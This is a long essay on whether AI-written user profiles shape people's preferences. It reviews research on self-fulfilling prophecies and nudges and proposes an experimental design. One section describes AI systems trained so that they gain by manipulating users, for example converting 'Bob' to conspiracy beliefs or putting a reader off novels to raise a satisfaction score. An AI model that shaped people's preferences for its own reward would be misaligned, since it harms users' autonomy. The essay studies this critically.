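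Resistance may fade with repetition too. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the third group. By the fifth session, the gap for the group with written descriptions had shrunk by about half. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the early reluctance was reactance to a model that seemed to have too much information about them. But the model with conversation summaries had no summaries to use in the first session, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

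The idea with the least evidence is that people who share a profile of their interests may feel bound to live up to it. *It's not you, it's me*, a study of Instagram posts, similarly suggests that because posts remain visible and other people respond to them, they influence how someone presents themselves later. *An examination of the impact of online feedback and social distance* reports that positive online feedback strengthened adolescents' implicit sense of identity, but it didn't involve profiles. In the petition experiments, a chatbot that led people through increasingly firm commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, but people made those commitments to the chatbot, not in public. The personality experiment by Walther and colleagues found no sign that an audience adds to the effect. Public commitment could plausibly make a profile's effect last, but none of these studies tested this.

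There is stronger evidence that personal information can affect what people do by guiding the system's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. The figure was 77.7% when the model had access to their personal details and 73.6% when it did not. This difference is small and based on self-reports, which may be overstated, since 59.5% of people who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

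A profile can also turn a brief shift into a lasting record. Rahman and colleagues warn that a system that asks about someone's values just after a conversation may record priorities that the conversation itself made prominent. An assistant that updates its memory after a chat about a promotion might write that the user puts career first. That line will still influence the assistant's advice the following month, even though it may no longer be true ten minutes after the chat.

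### Whether ordinary life undoes the change

Most changes caused by a profile will arguably disappear on their own. Rahman and colleagues distinguish between a person's general ranking of values, which usually changes slowly over years, and the values that are prominent at a particular moment, which depend on the situation. If tastes work the same way, a line in a profile might change what Marta wants tonight but not her general taste. She watches sitcoms on weeknights because she is tired, and she will still be tired after reading that she is a serious viewer. Her friends also influence how she sees herself, and they probably won't all push her toward what the profile describes. If she does start watching slow dramas, she will find out whether she enjoys them.

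This argument is persuasive for tastes that people test often, but weaker when the profile also determines what they get to try. If the service mostly offers Marta quiet films, she will probably enjoy some of them, and she won't discover how much she would have liked the comedies it left out. Habit can also help the change last, because once she has spent a winter watching quiet films, her new taste will be harder to change, just as her old one was.

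Even a brief shift in preferences can also affect some choices. Rahman and colleagues point to research showing that the values prominent during a decision are the best predictors of what people choose. In OpenAI's Singapore demonstration, an assistant remarks on a traveller's tastes while helping them book a trip, so the description comes while the traveller is deciding. Their preferences may return to normal by the evening, after they have already paid for the hotel.

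## When a change in preferences is objectionable

Friends, books and advice often change people's preferences, and people rarely mind. If a colleague talks about baking bread until Marta takes it up, the colleague has changed what she wants and done nothing wrong. Anyone who objects to change through a profile therefore has to explain how it differs. Keeping everyone's preferences fixed can also be wrong. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones.

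Suppose Daniel buys a novel every month or two and finishes about half of them. He reads in a shopping service's profile of him that he is "not really a reader". The service keeps recommending the same books, but over the next year he stops buying them. Several tests might show whether the service has wronged him, but each gives a doubtful answer in some cases.

### Asking the person

One test is whether Daniel approves of the change. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely without removing the others, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that a nudge passes the test if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to think, all the relevant evidence and no mistakes in reasoning.

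The remark about Daniel's reading may well pass the test of whether he later approves of its effect. Suppose that a year later he spends his evenings on podcasts, doesn't miss novels and says the profile got him right. He is then judging the profile by the preferences he has after giving up reading. If it had called him a reader and he had read more, he might have been just as pleased.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, puts such cases in a separate category, where people would be content with either outcome or the nudge itself produced the preferences they use to judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy either way. In Pettigrew's example, the government nudges someone who slightly prefers to remain childless into adopting. They come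 to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though the government knowingly changed what they wanted. Giving up novels is a much smaller matter, but the same difficulty arises whenever an influence changes the standard people later use to judge it.

Asking Daniel beforehand seems to give a better answer, because he enjoyed novels and would presumably have refused to let one sentence put him off them. But people can be wrong about what they will come to value. Someone certain they hate opera would refuse to let a friend change their mind, and might miss something they would have loved. Daniel may also have had no view beforehand, if he had never considered whether he was a reader.

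Requiring approval both before and after the change doesn't solve the problem either. Pettigrew shows this with a second would-be parent, who values the two possible lives as follows.

| When they judge | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adopting passes the test. But after adopting, they value their life at 12. If they had stayed childless, they would have continued to value it at 120, with a slight regret.

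Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values a person holds at different times. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. That is below 120, so the nudge fails.

Suppose Daniel now values a life with novels at 10 and a life without them at 8. If he would value the life without novels at 9 after giving them up, that life scores 8.25, and the influence fails. If he would value it at 18, it scores 10.5, and the influence passes. The influence would therefore be acceptable if the profile left him delighted with the change but not if it left him merely content, even if the profile itself had produced the delight. The nudge towards adoption in the earlier example also passes under Pettigrew's method, by 38 to 12, although it had seemed clearly wrong.

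Pettigrew thinks that people should normally give some weight to each of their past and future selves, but that they have a good deal of freedom over how much. This also makes the test hard to apply, because a service would have to work out how much Daniel cares about his future self, and many people have never decided how much they care about theirs.

### Openness, accuracy and interests

Whether Daniel could see an influence doesn't settle whether it was objectionable. A father who tells his son every day that he is stupid does so openly, but that doesn't make it acceptable. And plenty of harmless influences go unnoticed, as when someone picks up an older sister's taste in music. A visible profile is fairly open, because Daniel can read the sentence, but he may not notice its effect on him. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, most people who discussed personal topics noticed no change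 in how they saw themselves, although the group's self-descriptions had moved towards the chatbot's.

A false description seems worse than a true one, but the line about Daniel is hard to classify. The service counted his purchases and had no record of his library books. The line was true if a reader is someone who buys a lot of books. It may also have been true only of that year, because he had a new baby, and then turned a lull into a settled fact about him.

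Invented descriptions can also do good. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to bloom intellectually. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Other researchers have cautioned against overstating such effects, but few people would say that higher scores harmed the pupils, so one can object to deceiving the teachers without objecting to the change.

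Who gains from the change also matters. If the service earns more from films than from novels, Daniel has a reason to distrust what it writes about his reading. But a bookshop that called him a born reader would profit too, and its description might be right. A description can also do harm without benefiting anybody. For example, the shopping service may lose money when Daniel stops buying books.

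These tests are better at identifying changes that may be objectionable than at defining what makes a change objectionable. Daniel's complaint is strongest if he would have objected to the change beforehand and the service's evidence didn't support what it wrote. His approval a year later does little to weaken that complaint, because he might have approved of the opposite change too.

### When a description comes true

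By the end of the year, the profile looks accurate. King and Mertens explain why it would be a mistake for the service to cite Daniel's purchases as proof that it understood him all along.

They define a self-fulfilling prophecy by four elements: someone treats a prediction as credible, someone employs it by acting on it or just expecting the outcome, the situation is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about as a result. The description "not really a reader" works as a prediction about what Daniel will buy. He finds it credible because the service has his records, he employs it by skipping the book pages, his habits change in response, and he stops buying books.

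People may find a prediction credible for reasons unrelated to the evidence. King and Mertens mention the predictor's reputation, wishful thinking, and the lack of any other prediction. A situation can also be sensitive to a prediction in different ways. Daniel might read less, or the service might just record less of his reading, for instance by filing his audiobooks under entertainment.

Unlike Merton's original idea, this definition doesn't require the prediction to start out false. It also includes outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the profile makes Daniel give up novels in March, but a new job would have made him give them up in April. The profile still caused the change, just as a bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one.

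King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software fault has made the predictions essentially random. They use this example to show why later accuracy proves so little.

- One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime there, so the predictions appear to be right.
- Another rotates different officers through those places without changing how many are on patrol. The recorded crime doesn't match the predictions, and she starts looking for a fault.
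- A third sends officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress. They record less crime there, and she also sees that something is wrong.

All three had equally worthless predictions, but only the captain who made hers come true had no reason to doubt them. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals". If a similar fault added "not really a reader" to profiles at random, some users would believe it and buy fewer books. The service's sales data would then confirm the description for exactly the users it had changed most.

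It's also hard to hold anyone responsible. The analysts can say they only predicted crime, and the captain can say she only relied on their predictions. Similarly, the shopping service can say it only described Daniel, and Daniel only believed what his records seemed to show. His year without books then becomes evidence for the next profile, as the months of cooking without lentils did.

This problem can arise even when everyone understands the process. Doctors may predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support as a result. The patient's death then fulfils the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the test behind it was any good.

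King and Mertens exclude cases where everyone involved knows that the supposed prediction is meant to bring something about. For example, if Daniel types "I am a reader" into his own profile as a resolution, he is setting himself a goal. Their argument shows that the service can't use his behaviour after reading the profile to prove that the profile was right, but not that he is worse off without novels.

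### Systems that gain by changing people

The captain's mistake was an accident, but companies can also train AI systems in ways that reward them for changing people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In the standard model, an AI system takes a series of actions, a fixed reward function scores each one, and the system learns to get the highest total. In the paper's model, the scores also depend on the person's state of mind (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. The same action can then score well given the person's current state of mind and badly given their later one, or the reverse.

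In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores being shown one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, who scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. Its best plan over three or more steps is therefore to convert him, although he would have refused at the start. If only his final preferences count, one step is enough, because Bob approves of his conversion once he is a believer.

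Daniel's service would have a similar incentive if engineers trained it to maximise his satisfaction with what he bought. He abandons half his novels but likes nearly all the films he rents, so his average satisfaction would rise if he lost interest in novels. A profile sentence that put him off novels would raise the service's score, even if nobody at the company wanted him to read less. This could happen only if the company chose the wording of profiles based on its results, for instance by testing several versions and keeping the one that led to the highest ratings. A language model that only summarises his purchases isn't rewarded for what he does next.

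Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and find a serious cost in each.

| What counts | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Changing them early can pay off later, as with Bob |
| Their preferences at the end | Objections they had at the start carry no weight |
| Their preferences at the start | The system may hold them to views they would have outgrown, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
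| The preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and may still gain from influencing them |
| Their preferences at each moment, provided these develop as they would have without the system | There may be little the system can usefully do |
| Only their reaction to the next action | The system plans less well, and clickbait still pays |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
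| Every set of preferences they could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Relying on someone's original preferences can go wrong, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then finds that he hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

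The mathematics can't determine which option is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can look sinister or desirable when they change an example's story but keep its structure. A model of Daniel losing interest in novels could be identical to a model of a smoker losing interest in cigarettes. They also keep their examples deliberately simple and assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change. They prove that each option can fail but don't show how often it would in practice.

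### The cost of avoiding influence

The strictest options would protect Daniel, but they would also rule out much useful advice. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. If Daniel read in his profile that he abandons long novels but finishes nearly every short story collection, he would probably buy different books, and he might have good reason to be grateful.

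Hiding the profile from Daniel wouldn't end its influence either. It would still affect what he is shown, and he would have no description to disagree with. Anyone who objects to visible profiles because they change people therefore has to compare them with hidden ones, which also change people but make the change harder to notice.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider preventing all influence implausible. They criticise the last option in the table because doing nothing always satisfies it, so in real situations following it would often mean doing nothing. They propose five limits on influence instead.

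- The system should avoid setting people's immediate wants against their longer-term goals, identity and values.
- People should endorse the result when they look back on it.
- The system should not move preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- It should not add to factual errors that affect what people want.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

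The limit on factual errors would stop the service from telling Daniel that he hardly reads if he borrows a book every week. Under the limit on the size of the change, his preferences would be compared with those he would have developed without the profile, or perhaps with a human bookseller's advice. But the endorsement limit relies on the preferences people have after the change, so it has the same weakness as Thaler and Sunstein's test, and the other limits have to make up for it. Kanwal and Tran leave open how much change is too much and which baseline to use. They also accept that what would have happened without intervention is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

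*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that we need to understand what caused a change in people's moral preferences to decide whether an AI system should follow it. If people's later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, the system should ideally take them into account. For Daniel, this would mean recommending fewer novels if he stopped buying them because he had thought it over and realised that he never much enjoyed them. If he stopped because of one line in a profile, the service has less reason to treat the change as his considered view, although his purchases would look the same in both cases.

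A service that relied only on his older preferences would make a different mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which extends Carroll and colleagues' work from one user to a whole population, warns that systems tied strongly to people's past preferences become steadily less suitable as circumstances change.

### Who has authority over the description

One can ask who should decide what goes in the profile, rather than judge the change itself. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* (2022), Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues draw on three philosophers' accounts of personal identity to conclude that people form a view of themselves autonomously only if they can justify it and have some control over it.

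Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. Someone who buys few novels may still want to be a person who wants to read, and their purchases won't reveal that. Marya Schechtman argued that no single moment defines a person, because moments get their meaning from the story the person tells about their life. A company that decides how much data is enough to support a claim about someone, and when to discard old data, takes over part of telling that story.

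People's authority over their descriptions still has limits. In Schechtman's account, a person's story also has to make sense to others, and Charles Taylor thought that people learn to evaluate their desires partly by talking with them. On this view, Daniel can fairly ask what the line is based on and ask for a say in it. But if he never reads, he can't make himself a reader by editing the description.

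Engelmann and colleagues also recognise a drawback to showing people their profiles. People need to see a description to challenge it, but they may adopt it once they see it. To find out what users think about this, the researchers asked 368 social media users in the United States to imagine a platform that keeps a profile of inferences about them.

Of these users, 90.2% said the platform should let them correct errors, but only 60.2% said they would be motivated to do so. Most (84.1%) would compare the profile with how they saw themselves, but only 21.5% expected to re-evaluate their view of themselves as a result. A larger share, 41.1%, would look in the profile for ideas about new interests. At least 19% would therefore use it to find new interests without expecting to re-evaluate how they saw themselves, so their tastes could change even if their self-image didn't.

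Engelmann and colleagues wonder whether the participants were overconfident, since they were predicting their reactions to a profile they had never seen. Even people who would use a right to correct their profiles would only correct lines they disagree with, so once Daniel thinks of himself as someone who doesn't read, he won't correct the line that says so.

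## How to detect a change caused by the profile

Researchers can estimate how reading a profile affects a group's purchases by deciding at random who reads one, then comparing those who do with those who don't. They can't do this for one person, because they can't observe what he would have bought without reading it. If Daniel's shopping service found that he bought fewer novels in the year after he read his profile than in the year before, this would reveal very little about the profile's effect, because a new baby, a new job or a run of bad novels could also explain the fall.

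### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

People's preferences change for many reasons during a study. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, the trial in which people talked to an AI every day for 28 days, the share of all participants who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. Comparing the groups showed that the topic mattered as well as the daily use, because the share didn't rise among people assigned impersonal conversations.

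Noise in the first measurement can also look like a change caused by the profile. Suppose Marta usually rates quiet dramas at about 60 out of 100, but she rates them 75 in the first survey because she has just seen a superb one. The service uses a year of her viewing to write her profile, which puts her rating at 60. A month later she rates them 60. She seems to have moved 15 points, all the way to the profile, but she has only returned to her usual rating.

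If noise accounts for half of the variation in people's first ratings, a group picked for scoring 20 points above average will score only about 10 points above it the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular problem for profiles because a description based on a long record will often be close to a person's usual level, and a rating that follows an unusual one would tend to be closer to that level even without the profile.

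### Knowing that someone is watching

People may also behave differently once they know that someone is recording what they do. Marta could start choosing different films when she learns that the service is profiling her, before she reads the profile.

*Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied 316 American office workers who had agreed to let researchers collect their Facebook posts. The researchers used years of posts from before people joined the study to forecast how much they would have posted if they had not joined. They sorted participants into five clusters by personality, cognitive ability and wellbeing, and compared each cluster's posts with its forecast.

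| Cluster, as the researchers describe it | First two weeks | First 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Routine-oriented | 44% fewer posts | Returned towards the forecast |
| Emotionally stable and innovative | 26% fewer | Returned towards the forecast |
| Withdrawn and prone to stress | 36% more | 17% more |
| Positive and friendly | 70% more | 24% more |
| Curious and adventurous | No significant change | Rose over time |

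The study had no control group, because anyone who enrolled in one would have known about the study too. Saha and colleagues instead repeated the analysis for 150 random dates before people joined. Two clusters showed a significant change on one or two of those dates, and the others showed none. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the test can't rule out other events around the time people joined. Joining also involved more than being observed, since participants received sensors and a chance at several hundred dollars.

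People who think an AI is judging them may also try to present themselves in ways they think it will rate highly. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. People presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human to.

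In one of these experiments, one group described how they approach tasks without being told about any assessment. They scored 5.42 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. At least four days later, some members of the first group answered again, now expecting an AI to assess them, and their average rose from 5.39 to 5.87, although nobody had read a description of themselves. A service that told users it was profiling them, showed them their profiles and then found a rise of half a point might wrongly attribute the rise to the profiles.

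Applicants have more reason to impress an assessor than Marta has to impress a film app, so the effect on her would probably be smaller. Even a small effect could distort a study, since the effect of the profile may also be small.

### How much recommendations can do

The exposure route could easily hide the effect of reading a profile. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of recommendations in an earlier experiment on MovieLens. For each of more than a thousand users, they divided the 750 films that the site's software ranked highest into three sets at random. The site could recommend films from the first set. The researchers only asked users what they expected of films from the second, and did nothing with the third.

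Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films the researchers left alone, 1.4% of those the researchers only asked them about, and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. Drawing attention to a film therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. When users were unsure how good a film would be, a recommendation also moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction.

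Recommendations give people information about what they are likely to enjoy, even if they never see a written profile. If a study lets people's profiles alter their film recommendations, researchers could easily mistake the effect of those recommendations for an effect of reading the profile.

### An experiment with five groups

In a better study, participants would first rate various kinds of film. The service would use those ratings and their viewing history to estimate, from 0 to 100, how much each person likes quiet films. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to five groups.

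| Group | What people are told | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | The service has not written a description of them | Nothing |
| Hidden profile | The service has written one but won't show it during the study | Nothing |
| Accurate profile | The service has written one | Its best description |
| Raised profile | The service has written one | A description 10 points higher |
| Lowered profile | The service has written one | A description 10 points lower |

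Comparing the no-profile and hidden-profile groups would show the effect of knowing that a profile exists. Comparing the hidden and accurate groups would show what reading the service's normal profile adds. The season, new releases and the tendency of odd first ratings to return to normal would affect all five groups equally, so none of these could explain an average difference between them.

The raised and lowered profiles are necessary because an accurate description already matches people's preferences and so can do little to change them. Bauer and Gill found that predictions about repaying money changed people mainly when the predictions were wrong, and the same may be true of descriptions. A study with only accurate profiles could find no effect and miss the harm done by the mistakes in real profiles. Because people are assigned a version at random, the raised and lowered groups should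 have the same tastes on average, and any later difference between them must come from what they read.

A written description is harder to shift by ten points than a numerical score. "You love quiet films" expresses a stronger preference than "You like quiet films", but nobody knows how much stronger. Researchers could ask a separate group of people what score out of 100 each wording suggests, then choose wordings that those people score about 20 points apart.

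The service would also have to keep recommendations fixed. The safest way is to draw up each person's list before assigning the groups and use it until the study ends. If the list kept updating, a slight change in Marta's viewing during the first week would alter what she saw in the second, and the effect of reading the profile would again be mixed with the effect of seeing different recommendations. But people may tire of a list that never changes, so the study might have to stop after a few weeks.

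Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never open their profile. People who choose to open or edit their profile probably differ from those who don't. This is part of the difficulty with the MovieLens profile trial, which had no control group.

Researchers could instead adapt the design by Aridor and colleagues, randomising which lines of their profile each person sees. Marta might read the lines about quiet films and long films but not those about foreign films and comedies, and the researchers would check whether her tastes changed more on the subjects she had read about. This needs fewer people because it compares Marta with herself. But a line about quiet films could also affect her view of foreign ones, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

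Some people would read descriptions that the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong, so the researchers should tell everyone about this possibility beforehand and get their consent. This warning might make people more sceptical than ordinary users, so the study could underestimate the effect. The descriptions should cover low-stakes preferences, such as tastes in films or music, and leave out health, politics and relationships. After the main measurements, the researchers should tell people exactly what was changed and give them the original description. They should then ask for one more set of ratings, because learning that a description was false may not completely undo its influence.

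### Ratings, money and time

From ratings alone, researchers couldn't tell whether people's preferences had changed or only their answers. Even the way researchers ask for a rating can affect it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people rated AI answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers hid the underlying score from 1 to 100 so that people wouldn't anchor on a number. A study of profiles could also hide the numbers on its rating scale, particularly if the profile contains scores.

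Participants should also make choices that require them to give something up. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports that randomly assigned song recommendations changed how much people would pay for the songs. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a later review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports that people would pay almost 20% more for each extra star in the predicted rating. The effect persisted even when people had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price, so they weren't only guessing about unfamiliar music.

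*Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization* (Farronato, 2026), a study registered in February 2026, describes a way to measure such choices over a longer period. The plan is to track about 1,500 people's browsing for three weeks. Most participants state the smallest payment they would accept to use the ad setting they like less, whether that is personalised or ordinary ads. They are then randomly offered $0 or $25, and a browser extension switches their setting if the offer is high enough. They have no reason to exaggerate, because their answer affects whether they switch but not how much they are offered. The researchers ask again at the end to see whether trying the other setting has changed the answer.

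Researchers could do the equivalent with Marta by giving her £10 and asking for the most she would pay to see a particular quiet drama. They would then draw a price at random. If the price was no higher than her answer, she would pay it and see the film. Otherwise, she would keep the £10.

Researchers should take these measurements immediately after people read their profiles and again several weeks later. Adomavicius and colleagues note that few studies have examined whether a predicted rating's influence lasts, and suggest delays of a day to a month. The later test should take place outside the app, with no profile on the screen. If Marta still favours quiet films when a cinema offers her a free ticket, she is less likely to be repeating a line she has just read or trying to please the service.

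### Uptake as a number

Researchers can express uptake as the difference in later preference divided by the difference in description:

uptake = (later average in the raised group − later average in the lowered group) ÷ (average description in the raised group − average description in the lowered group)

An uptake of 0 means the description had no effect on average, and an uptake of 1 means people moved as far as the description did. A negative uptake means they moved away from it.

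Suppose the participants' average liking for quiet films starts at 55. The raised group reads descriptions that average 65 and the lowered group reads descriptions that average 45, a difference of 20 points. A month later, the raised group averages 56 and the lowered group 51, a difference of 5 points. Uptake is therefore 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

A before-and-after comparison of the same figures would be misleading. The raised group went up by 1 point and the lowered group went down by 4, which suggests that people resist being told they like something and readily accept being told they don't. The same changes could also occur if everyone's liking for quiet films fell by 1.5 points that month and each description moved its readers 2.5 points in the direction it described. The accurate-profile group could help decide between these explanations. If its average fell to 53.5, the descriptions had an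 equally large effect in both directions.

In the earlier experiments on predicted ratings, Adomavicius and colleagues found that people's ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star added to the prediction, which is an uptake of 0.35 by the same calculation. They measured this within minutes, so an uptake of 0.25 after a month would be much more striking.

### How many people it would take

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance because people's tastes vary so much. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want to detect a 3-point difference between two groups. If the descriptions are 20 points apart, a 3-point difference corresponds to an uptake of 0.15.

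By convention, researchers often accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These standards correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of people needed in each group is then:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 3² ≈ 697

Each group therefore needs about 700 people, and five groups need 3,500, but some will drop out. In the experiment by Goergen and colleagues that had an unassessed group, 1,138 of 1,485 people returned for the second stage. At that return rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,600 people, and more people would probably drop out if the delay were several weeks.

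With 700 people per group, the uptake of 0.25 in the example would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.35. That would be enough to show that the profile had an effect, but the size of the effect would still be fairly uncertain.

Adjusting for people's ratings from before the study can reduce the number of people needed, even though those ratings are a poor guide on their own. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation, and each group needs only about 360 people. A large service could recruit that many in an afternoon, but most university researchers couldn't. Even MovieLens, which had 1,775 active users during its profile trial, could have put only 355 in each group. Without the adjustment, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 4 points, but not one of 3.

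### When a profile seems to become more accurate

If reading a profile moves people towards it, the profile will seem to improve even when the service has no new information about them. Suppose a profile rates someone's liking for quiet films at 60 when it is 40. If uptake is 0.25, each reading closes a quarter of the remaining gap between the person's liking and the profile's figure.

| When | Person's liking | Profile | Error |
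|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| After one reading | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| After two readings | 48.75 | 60 | 11.25 |

The error has fallen by 44%, entirely because the person changed. This example assumes that a second reading has the same proportional effect as the first, which nobody seems to have tested. But even one reading would make the service seem to understand this person better than it did.

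Something like this may have happened in a study of real AI-written profiles. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had an AI system read 90 days of workplace meetings and chats for each of 20 people. The system then rated each person's communication style on 92 statements, including how talkative, funny and structured they were. The participants had already rated themselves on the same statements. The two sets of ratings differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale.

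Participants then saw both sets of scores side by side, along with the AI's reasons and excerpts from their own conversations. In 73 of 411 reviews of individual traits, they changed their own rating, adopting the AI's score in 31 and choosing a score in between in 42. Shang and colleagues therefore think that the original comparison understated how well the system's scores fitted people.

The participants may be right about some of the changes. One had said they didn't often make other people laugh, and then read examples of themselves doing it. Another decided they had underestimated how much they talked. The excerpts gave these people evidence about their behaviour, and it is sensible to revise a rating in response to evidence.

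The AI tended to rate people too favourably. For precision in communication, its scores were 1.69 points higher than people's own. One participant concluded, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". They may have discovered something about themselves or just accepted a compliment. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have revised their ratings just from thinking about them again. Participants defended their own rating in 142 reviews, so they didn't accept everything the AI said.

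Randomly raising or lowering some of the AI's scores would help to show whether people are learning from the profile or being persuaded by it. If they moved towards the altered scores as often as towards the original ones, their agreement with a profile after reviewing it would be poor evidence that it was right. Colleagues who hadn't seen the profile could also rate the participants, which would give a comparison that the profile couldn't have influenced.

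A film service can run a similar check with the hidden-profile group by comparing each profile with the later preferences of the person it describes, who hasn't read it. If the error stays at 20 points in that group but falls to 15 among people who read theirs, the 5-point improvement is a false gain.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

An uptake of 0.25 would show that reading the profile changed people, but not why. Researchers could investigate the cause by changing the conditions, because identity uptake, anchoring, expectations and reactance should each produce different results.

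| Test | Identity uptake | Anchoring | Expectation | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure behaviour the profile doesn't mention | The effect spreads | Little or no spread | Spreads only where someone might expect it | Little or no spread |
| Say that the description is of someone else | The effect disappears | The effect remains | The effect disappears | The resistance disappears |
| Let other people see the profile | Little difference | No difference | The effect grows | Resistance may grow |
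| Make the wording pushy | Little difference | Little difference | The effect may grow | People move away from the description |

To test whether the profile's effect spreads beyond films, researchers could offer Marta a choice of novels after she reads that she likes quiet, serious films. She should become more likely to pick a serious novel only if the profile has changed how she sees herself. The recommendations must stay fixed here too, because watching serious films for a month could give anyone a taste for serious books.

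Adomavicius and colleagues describe an experiment similar to the second test in the table. A high or low number next to a joke influenced people's ratings about equally whether it was a personal prediction or other users' average rating. This fits anchoring, because an average gives no information about the reader's own taste. But an average is also evidence of how good the joke is, and people may have taken that into account. A study of profiles could avoid this problem by showing Marta a description of one randomly chosen stranger, whose taste would be much weaker evidence of a film's quality.

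The same review gives a reason to doubt that a written profile works as a simple anchor. Lists of top picks influenced people's later ratings when the lists included predicted scores, but had no detectable effect otherwise. If a written profile without numbers still changed people's ratings, researchers would have to take the other explanations more seriously.

The third test is similar to Bauer and Gill's private condition, in which the investor hadn't seen the prediction. Half of the participants would learn that their friends can read the profile, and the others would learn that nobody else can. But Marta may still think that the service expects something of her, even when she reads her profile alone. Goergen and colleagues tested beliefs of this kind by asking some people to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These people then presented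 themselves as less analytical than those who expected a human assessor, which reversed the usual effect. Researchers could tell some readers that the film service values surprising choices. If those readers stopped following their profiles, their beliefs about what the service expects would be a likely explanation.

For the last test, some people would read "You seem to enjoy quiet films" and others "You're a quiet-film person, so stick to quiet films." If people moved towards quiet films after the gentle version but away from them after the pushy one, that would suggest reactance. If the pushy version merely had less effect, people might have found it less believable.

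The raised and lowered profiles also help identify readers who have only found better words for their tastes, because a random ten-point increase gives these readers no reason to like quiet films more. If the profile helped people without changing their preferences, both groups should become more satisfied with what they choose, and the gap between their preferences should be the same as in people who read nothing.

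More than one mechanism may operate at once, and different people may respond for different reasons. A single result in the table would therefore be weak evidence for any one explanation, so researchers should say in advance what pattern of results they would expect under each.

### When opposite responses cancel out

Opposite responses can cancel out in an average, as they did in the granola bar experiments. In the Facebook study, the changes in the four clusters that responded average to a 9% rise over the first two weeks, but that figure doesn't accurately describe any of the four.

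Suppose half of the people who read a raised profile move 6 points towards it and the other half move 6 points away. Their average doesn't change, so the main comparison shows no effect. Their ratings become more spread out, but the standard deviation rises only from 20 to about 20.9. With 700 people per group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Checking for a wider spread is worthwhile, but it will miss many changes of this kind.

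Farronato's plan also includes analysing the size of each person's change regardless of its direction, so that changes don't cancel out if some people come to like personalised ads more and others less. Random noise also produces changes, so the measured change will be above zero even for people whose preferences are stable. It is informative only if it is larger in one group than in another.

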